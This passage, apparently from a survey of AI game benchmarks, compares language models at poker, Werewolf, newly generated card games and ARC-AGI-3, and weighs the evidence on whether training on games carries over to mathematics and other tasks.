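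| Model, February 2026 | Chess rating | Place in Werewolf | Poker, mbb per hand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 3 | +466 | 400 to 540 |
| o3 | 1,009 | – | +297 | 220 to 380 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 7 | +271 | 150 to 390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 4 | +176 | 120 to 240 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 5 | +128 | 60 to 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | 2 | +55 | 0 to 120 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | – | −101 | −180 to −20 |
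| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | 1 | −152 | −190 to −110 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | 6 | −192 | −270 to −100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 8 | −949 | −1,030 to −870 |

Even after 180,000 hands per model, the margin of error for GPT-5.2 is about 70 mbb per hand, more than the 50 that professionals aim to win. The test can rank these models only because they differ so much.

Skill at chess did not predict skill at poker. Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and Werewolf but came eighth in poker, where it played too cautiously. It folded 44% of the time when an opponent opened with a raise, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. At the other extreme, GPT-5 mini opened with a raise on 98% of its hands and lost more than a player who folds every time would.

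GPT-5 mini also distorted the other models' results. It accounted for about two-thirds of all the losses in the table, and playing against it raised each other model's result by an average of 105 mbb per hand. Grok 4, which gained more than most, won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It might not have finished third if the weakest player had been a different model.

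By 31 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had entered the published table in second place with 319 mbb per hand, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

Werewolf tests persuasion and deception in ordinary language. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a player each night. By day, everyone discusses whom to expel and votes. Each night, one villager, the seer, can check a player's role, and another, the doctor, can protect someone. When Gemini 3 Pro controlled all eight players under the usual rules, the villagers won 73% of games. The seer could reveal itself at once and rely on the doctor's protection every night, so the designers barred the doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row. This and three other changes reduced the villagers' win rate to 57%. The ratings, based on 31,472 games, compare models in the same role, so playing the stronger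 side more often doesn't raise a model's rating.

### Poker with ten seats

As of 23 December 2025, Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had ranked 17 models over 20,000 hands of ten-player no-limit hold'em. Each game lasts 100 hands, chips carry over between hands, and a model that loses all its chips is out. The ratings depend on finishing order rather than the amount won, so a model with a comfortable lead may do best by protecting it, as in Mahjong.

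GPT-5.2 came first here too, with a rating of 1,132 on a scale where new models start at 1,000. DeepSeek V3.2, which lost chips in Game Arena, reached 1,090. Gemini 3 Flash came third with a cautious style. Cautious play loses fewer chips at a ten-player table, where a player makes each of the two forced bets only once every ten hands. A player who folds every hand loses about 150 mbb per hand with ten players, compared with 750 with two.

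To control for luck, ten of the models first played ten fixed sequences of shuffles, each with ten different seatings. Vals AI found that a model could finish first in one seating and go out early in another. Later entrants played at least 50 games each, which is not many given how much the results varied. GPT-5.1 placed seven positions below its predecessor, GPT-5, but it is hard to tell whether it was weaker. The tournament that o3 won is even less conclusive, because about 3,800 hands are too few to distinguish an edge of less than about 400 mbb per hand from luck.

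A single ranking can also hide differences between skills. *Poker Arena* (2026) scored seven models on nine aspects of their play over 50 tournaments, and four of the models led on at least one aspect.

### How far the models are from a specialised program

A model's winnings from other language models depend on how badly those models play. A fixed, strong opponent avoids this problem. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that combines self-play learning with search during the hand. Their company sells the program as a training tool and so has an interest in the result, but the program is clearly strong. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands.

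| Player | Against GTO Wizard AI, March 2026, mbb per hand | In Game Arena, early 2026, mbb per hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 ± 30 | – |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 ± 37 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | +319 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −223 ± 101 | +176 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −301 ± 75 | −152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 | – |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 | +271 |
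| Folding every hand | −646 ± 33 | – |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 | – |

Every language model lost. Grok 4, which placed third in Game Arena, did about as badly as a player who folds every hand. The two tests used different stack sizes and instructions, but the difference in results suggests that much of Grok 4's success in Game Arena came from beating weak opponents.

Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are still far below superhuman play, but the best results are quite good by the standards of older programs. GPT-5.3 lost slightly less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had, although GTO Wizard AI may have improved since 2022. GPT-5.3, which was not built for poker, lost 160 mbb per hand, close to the 147 that four human specialists lost to Libratus in 2017. The comparison is loose because the opponents were different programs. GPT-4, less than three years older than GPT-5.3, lost more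 than twice as much as a player who folds every hand.

Provost and colleagues needed so few hands because they corrected the results for luck with AIVAT, the method used in DeepStack's match. Longer tests are expensive. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time. At that price, the 180,000 hands each model played in Game Arena would cost about $69,000.

These losses don't reflect one important weakness, which is choosing among equally good actions with the wrong probabilities. A model that does this loses nothing extra to an equilibrium opponent, just as someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so a program that did could win more from the model than the table shows.

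### Bet sizes, bluffing rates and beliefs

The models' most basic error is misreading their own cards. GPT-5.3 mistook two cards of the same suit for cards of different suits, or the reverse, in about 2% of hands. The mistake usually came at the start of the hand and affected the rest of it. Provost and colleagues found the same error in every model they tested.

They also found that models choose an action for the hand they hold without accounting for how they would play the other hands they could hold. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who notices this can fold whenever GPT-5.3 raises again. Pluribus avoided this problem by computing a policy for every hand it could hold before acting.

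*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) suggests that the training data is part of the cause. Many people play to exploit their opponents, and their games and commentary rarely show the probabilities that equilibrium play requires. A model can therefore learn to explain poker fluently but still bluff at the wrong rate.

Language models have trouble choosing bet sizes even with help. *PokerSkill* (2026) describes software that classifies the model's hand and gives the model a betting budget. Models using it still sometimes bet the whole pot with a medium-strength hand when betting half would have earned more. They also made decisions that were reasonable in each betting round but did not add up to a sensible plan for the hand. These observations come from hands in which the models lost heavily, so they do not show how common the errors are.

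Errors in bet size and bluffing rate are connected. If a player bets x into a pot of P, an opponent who calls risks x to win P + x. Calling breaks even when the share of bluffs among the bets is

x / (P + 2x)

That gives one bluff in every four bets of half the pot, as in the bluffing game, and one in every three bets of the whole pot. A model that changes its bet size but not how often it bluffs becomes exploitable, even if each choice looks reasonable on its own.

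### Games that nobody has played before

Poker books, strategy websites and records of real hands are available as training text. Game Arena's designers chose the PokerStars format partly because models had probably seen it often, which reduces misunderstandings but makes the test more familiar. In chess, the models kept opening with the Sicilian Defence, so the designers ran a second version that started from 20 different openings. The ranking hardly changed. Memorised openings are therefore unlikely to explain the chess results, but poker had no similar check.

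*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by generating new games. Its software combines betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous moves and chances to look at hidden cards, and writes a rulebook for each game. In one game, each player has three private cards from a deck of eight and may get to peek at an opponent's card. A pair of jacks adds three points to a hand at the end, and each king subtracts three. The software rejects games that are too long or too lopsided under random play. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the researchers chose 50 of those that differed from each other as much as possible.

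Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, after which the models exchanged seats and played a second deal. They had no memory of earlier deals. The ratings are in chips, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts the gap between their results in a game.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
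| GPT-5.4 | April–May | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April–May | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–May | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–May | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The September models played only three to five opponents each, so their ratings are less certain. The results don't show that they are better than the best April models. Many of the games may be too easy to reveal any difference.

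Shadarevian and colleagues computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games and had ten models play against them. The five strongest models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal (95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28). The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. Against the equilibrium opponent, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any alternative. That is much closer to perfect play than any language model came in the hold'em test, but these games are far smaller than hold'em, and the hardest ones were too large to solve.

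Even the strongest models almost always gave the same answer to the same situation instead of randomising. As in the hold'em test, an equilibrium opponent does not exploit this, so the researchers also estimated how much an opponent who knew the models' choices could gain. The gain was only about 0.06 chips per deal against the strongest models and 0.13 against the weakest. The calculation assumes that the models play at equilibrium in their other moves, so the true figures could be higher.

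Another experiment tested how well models exploit an opponent whose strategy they know. Language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and other models played against those strategies. Reading the opponent's strategy beforehand improved a model's result by 0.72 chips per game. On five games with a known best response, GPT-5.4 played about as well as possible when it could read the strategy, and closed 81% of the gap between the worst response and the best when it could not. The models can therefore use an accurate description of an opponent, but they have little chance to work one out from a single deal.

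A model cannot recall a solution to a new game, but it can still apply general knowledge of betting and bluffing, the ability Shadarevian and colleagues want to measure. If familiarity with poker explained the ranking, the ranking should appear more strongly in games closer to the well-known research versions of poker. They found no such pattern after accounting for the games' complexity.

### How much the surrounding software matters

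A test score measures a model together with the software and instructions around it. In Diplomacy, changing the instructions tripled one model's wins. The setup may also have affected results in the poker tests. In Game Arena, GPT-5.2 was instructed to play an equilibrium strategy and could see earlier hands, and it reraised 35% of the time against an opening raise. In the GTO Wizard test, which treated every hand separately, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its best cards. The difference may come from the models themselves or from their instructions and opponents, which also differed.

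*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition that let developers build whatever they liked around a language model. Seventy-six teams entered 944 agents in four games: Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops between battlefields; a three-player prisoner's dilemma with conversation; the word game Codenames; and Secret Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf. Some teams added memory or let the agent run code, and the best agents often relied on software that structured their decisions. A high rank was therefore evidence of how well the whole system played, and only indirectly of how well the language model did.

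Rule-breaking also distorted the ratings. In Secret Mafia, a small group of agents made so many invalid moves that other agents could rise in the ranking without playing better. The problem was much smaller in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers have since published a fixed set of high-ranked agents that make few errors, so that developers can test new agents against the same opponents. This makes later ratings easier to compare, although developers could tune an agent to beat that particular set.

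*Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, has language models write poker programs instead of playing the game themselves. Each model writes a program and revises it over five stages, and the finished programs play each other in six-player games. Among the models of 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most successful programs. A finished program can play many hands with little compute and draw random numbers whenever its policy requires them, which avoids two of the difficulties above. But the result depends on programming skill as well as on understanding poker, and a single bug can make a good strategy lose.

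## Whether skill at games carries over to anything else

Critics of game research object that winning at poker or Dota 2 shows only that a program can play that game. This objection combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that a trained program is useless at any other task, that the method used to train it will not work elsewhere, and that a high score at a game does not predict ability at anything else.

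### Skill that training can buy

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. When a person plays chess well, we can infer some general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers can raise its skill by building in knowledge of the game or adding training data.

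Chollet illustrated this with a program that stores game situations together with a good action for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and copies the action. Given a simulator and enough storage, such a program could master any video game, but nothing it had stored would help it with a different one. Chollet considered the deep-learning systems of 2019 much the same, and gave OpenAI Five as an example. Despite its enormous practice, it could use only a small pool of heroes, and it soon met ordinary players who could "reliably beat it".

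The last point is overstated, since few teams could do so repeatedly. The small pool of heroes is better evidence, and the later attacks on KataGo are better still.

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, as learning Go from a blank slate. Marcus (2018) replied in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that its programmers had supplied the rules, the tree search and a type of network that recognises a pattern anywhere on the board. They had also built in the symmetries of the Go board, which they left out for chess. DeepStack needed different machinery for poker, and Marcus expected many other kinds of problem to need their own.

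Later game programs have weakened that prediction. Student of Games played chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard with one algorithm, and the Ataraxos team used one recipe in four games. But people still had to provide a simulator containing the rules, and often more, such as the records of human games that AlphaStar and Cicero relied on. Marcus underestimated how many games one method could cover, but was right that these programs do not start from nothing.

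### Agents on levels they have not seen

The mildest test of whether an agent's skill carries over is to change the level and keep the game the same. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels come from a generator. The researchers trained nine agents, each for 256 million steps on a different number of levels, and then tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels.

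The Procgen benchmark, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), extends the idea to 16 games. Its generators vary the layout and look of each level, and where and when objects appear, so memorising a few levels helps little.

Chollet objects that tests like CoinRun are still too easy. The new levels come from the same generator as the old ones, and developers can use it to produce as much training material as they like. An agent that passes has learned to handle variations of one game. The CoinRun results fit this argument, because agents did better on new levels after training on thousands more levels.

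Some learning carries over between games. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) cites several earlier studies in which training on certain Atari games helped a network learn others faster. Learning a second game faster is much less than being able to play it without further training.

The champion programs at hidden-information games have not shown more flexibility than those at chess and Go. Ataraxos's developers trained a new program for each game, and OpenAI had to modify its network, a process it called "surgery", to keep it working when Dota 2's rules changed. The claim that skill does not transfer is largely correct for these agents.

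### Methods that left the games

Training methods have carried over much more than skill at the games has. The robot hand is the clearest case, because OpenAI documented that it trained the hand with the same system it used for Dota 2. It reused the software and the learning algorithm, but the hand needed its own simulator, reward and training run.

PPO, the policy gradient method behind OpenAI Five, also helped to train language models. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning was first applied to these models to make their answers match human preferences, using algorithms such as PPO. PPO existed before OpenAI Five, so it did not come from work on Dota 2. Its success in both areas shows that the method is general, and Dota 2 added evidence that it works at very large scale.

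The connection between poker search and reasoning models is looser. Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. In public talks, he has said that poker showed how much a program can gain by thinking longer before it acts. Libratus supports that general lesson, since much of its strength came from subgame solving. But subgame solving needs exact rules and a list of the hands an opponent might hold, while a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps in text. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest benchmark, traces OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a language model to write such steps. Brown's account is credible as a history of his own ideas, but it does not show that any poker algorithm went into the models.

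AlphaZero's method has been applied outside board games since 2019, when Chollet wrote that AlphaZero had found no such application. In 2023 DeepMind presented AlphaDev, a program based on AlphaZero that found faster sorting routines, which a widely used C++ library adopted. Computer code suits the method because a machine can run each candidate and check whether it is correct and fast. There is much less public evidence of deployed uses for methods specific to hidden information. GTO Wizard uses search of this kind in a commercial program, but that program is sold to poker players.

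All these successes had a clear reward and an easy way to try things out. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar limit for reasoning models, which can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets the second condition because software can check a final answer. Driving is harder, and Chollet cites a finding that 30 million recorded situations were not enough to train a network to drive by imitation. Negotiation is harder still, because a simulator would have to predict how people respond.

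### Training language models on poker and testing them on mathematics

Language models allow a more direct test of transfer, since the same model can play a game and then take an exam. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on three small text games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a three-card game much like the bluffing game solved earlier. They then gave the models eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. None of the training involved exam questions.

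One model played both sides of every game, which created a problem. A seat can be worth more than the other even when both players play perfectly, so a win from the better seat is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average b of the results for each role in each game, and trained on

advantage = result − b(game, role)

Without separate averages, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their scores on the reasoning tests fell.

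For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 game records produced by a larger model. The table gives average scores on the eight tests, in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating game records | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
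| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together. The gains also depended on the opponent. Training against a fixed language model brought smaller gains, which levelled off once the learner found ways to exploit it, and training against random play brought none.

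Liu and colleagues conclude that the games teach habits of reasoning that also work in mathematics. They had another language model, GPT-4.1, label the reasoning in games and in mathematics answers. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics answers, and calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics answers. These figures are consistent with transfer but do not show that the models learned the habits from the games.

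Part of the gains may have come simply from learning to work through a problem and state a clear answer, which helps on any test. The first three models in the table are "base" models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. Before game training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing at random won 31.3%. Octothinker started at 22.1% on a four-option science test, where guessing would score 25%. Models that score below chance may be failing to give usable answers.

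The last two rows of the table support this reading. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the DeepSeek model had already received such training, and self-play improved them by only 2.0 and 1.4 points. An ordinary instruction-trained model also won 57.6% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over six games, close to the 59.5% won by the base model trained on all three games. But better answering habits may not explain everything, because imitation also teaches a model how to answer, and self-play did better than imitation for every model.

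### Why gains on Qwen models need controls

Another reason for caution is that some Qwen models improve on mathematics tests after almost any training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. The model's score on MATH-500, one of the tests Liu and colleagues used, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Llama models improved little or got worse when rewarded at random.

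The test problems may have been in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, while a Llama model did so 3.8% of the time. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated calculations, on which only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled because other researchers have found gains from random rewards in other model families.

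Training against random opponents failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which is some evidence that their gains need a meaningful reward. It is also reassuring that Octothinker, a Llama-based model, gained an average of 5.7 points on the six mathematics tests.

A partial replication by Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), reported in *Stratagem*, found a much smaller effect. They ran the official SPIRAL code on Qwen3-4B-Base, and by their figures the average gain over the same eight tests was 4.4 points, compared with the 10.5 that Liu and colleagues reported. Half of that gain came from one mathematics test, Minerva, while the score on another, AMC-23, fell from 50% to 45%. The match with the original experiment was not exact, since Feng and colleagues used two graphics processors instead of eight and their starting scores differed on several tests. Still, the size of the effect appears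 to depend heavily on details of training and testing.

Their own method changes the reward to favour reasoning that might be useful elsewhere:

modified advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 assigns both scores based on the model's reasoning. φ is higher when the reasoning uses general ideas, such as expected value, instead of rules of thumb about kings and queens. ψ is higher when the reasoning develops over the course of a game. Using these scores restored the average gain to about 10 points. However, the model was now trained partly on GPT-4's assessment of its reasoning, so the gain cannot be attributed to the game result alone. Some of the most striking improvements are also based on very few questions. The score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, doubled from 10% to 20%, which is three more correct answers.

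### Games compared with mathematics and code

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared training on games with the usual alternatives, mathematics and programming. The researchers used the same learning method to train copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. The games were mostly single-player puzzles, arcade games and exploration games shown as grids of text symbols. The researchers then tested every model on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs.

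| Training | Reasoning Gym problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Game training leads mathematics training by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. The interval covers uncertainty from the choice of test problems but not from training, because each model was trained only once. The comparison also favours games somewhat, because each game task can generate new situations while the mathematics and programming problems stayed the same. Some Reasoning Gym problems are games, but in a test with a tighter limit on answer length, game training also raised the score on the non-game problems, from 48.5% to 58.1%.

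The gains did not carry over to harder and more practical tests. On recent mathematics competitions, the score went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, it went from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on another software test it went from 8.0% to 8.9%. None of these changes is statistically significant. Training on games therefore seems to help most with problems that resemble games, or with models that have had little other training.

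The skills a model learns from a game may also be quite specific. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained an image-reading model on simple visual games. Playing Snake helped it with questions about coordinates, while a game about rotating objects helped with angles and lengths. But training the model to imitate records of Snake games made it 9.7% worse at mathematics. Imitation had helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment, possibly because their records included the reasoning of a larger model.

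Models' poker may improve less than the test scores suggest. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* found that rewarding language models for final results or for individual steps did not effectively improve their own poker policies. In *SPIRAL*, the win rate against Gemini in Kuhn poker rose from 21.5% to 53.9%, but a model can win more often against one opponent without playing close to equilibrium.

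### Whether a game score predicts other scores

A game might be a good test of abilities a model already has, even if playing it teaches the model little. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared 13 language models' results on six video games with their results on other benchmarks. Scores on mathematics and programming tests were most closely related to scores on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and Tetris. Scores on language tests were more closely related to scores on Ace Attorney, a dialogue-heavy courtroom game. These patterns are tentative because there were only 13 models, and many of them are either good or bad at most things.

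Game scores can also reflect memorization. In Ace Attorney, models whose output more closely resembled fan transcripts available online tended to score higher, but this correlation disappeared after the researchers disguised names and reworded the text. Scores also depended on software that helped the models read the screen and remember past moves. Without it, 40% of runs did no better than random play, compared with about 13% when the models had it.

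Skill at one game may not even predict skill at another. Across the ten models in Kaggle Game Arena, the rank correlation between chess and poker was only about 0.16, where 1 means the same order in both games and 0 means no relationship. A poker score is therefore best treated as evidence only about poker until someone shows that it predicts something else.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

To address the weaknesses of game benchmarks, Chollet proposed testing systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers had seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, applied this idea to games in *ARC-AGI-3*, released in March 2026. The benchmark contains 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys or a pointer, but gets no instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The designers avoided words,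 numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones.

The score depends on efficiency. If a typical successful human tester needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model earns

level score = (h/a)², where h/a counts as at most 1.15

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25%. The test stops a model that reaches five times the human number, which would have earned 4%. Later levels count for more, and a model that completes only some of a game's levels cannot get full marks.

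At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The Foundation contrasts these scores with people, who "can solve 100% of the environments", but that figure is not an average person's score. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it, so the 100% means that some people could solve each game at first sight.

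The low scores also did not mean that the models were unable to work out such games. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. The text versions were not exact copies and did not require the model to be efficient, but its success suggests that the visual format caused much of the difficulty.

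By November 2026 the scores had changed completely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A model that completed every level with equal efficiency would score 79% by using about 12% more actions than the human baseline, and 70.3% by using about 19% more.

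The standard scores compare models more fairly. In the Foundation's early tests, software designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. A perfect score with adapted software shows what the model and software can do together, and how to interpret it depends on how much knowledge of the games went into the adaptation.

Developers may also have achieved some of the improvement by training on many similar games, as Chollet described. The Foundation believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks. In one puzzle from those benchmarks, Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour, although nobody had told it the code. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, but warns that those games may have been in the models'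 training data. The private games, which the designers deliberately made different from the public ones, reduce this risk but cannot rule out training on other unfamiliar-looking games.

The new results overturn one part of the critique. Leading models can now learn many unfamiliar games in nearly as few actions as people, so the need for thousands of practice levels is no longer a general limit of AI systems. In 2019 Chollet accepted that deep learning might eventually generalise more strongly, but said that beating champions could not demonstrate it. The criticism of OpenAI Five and similar agents stands, because each was built to play a single game. Chollet's definition also counts everything a system learned beforehand, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions inside the game, so the benchmark cannot show how much earlier training the models needed to learn this quickly.

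ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules and the goal, but not another player's cards or plans. The newly generated card games in *GENSTRAT* are closer to a hidden-information version of this test, although the model gets a rulebook.
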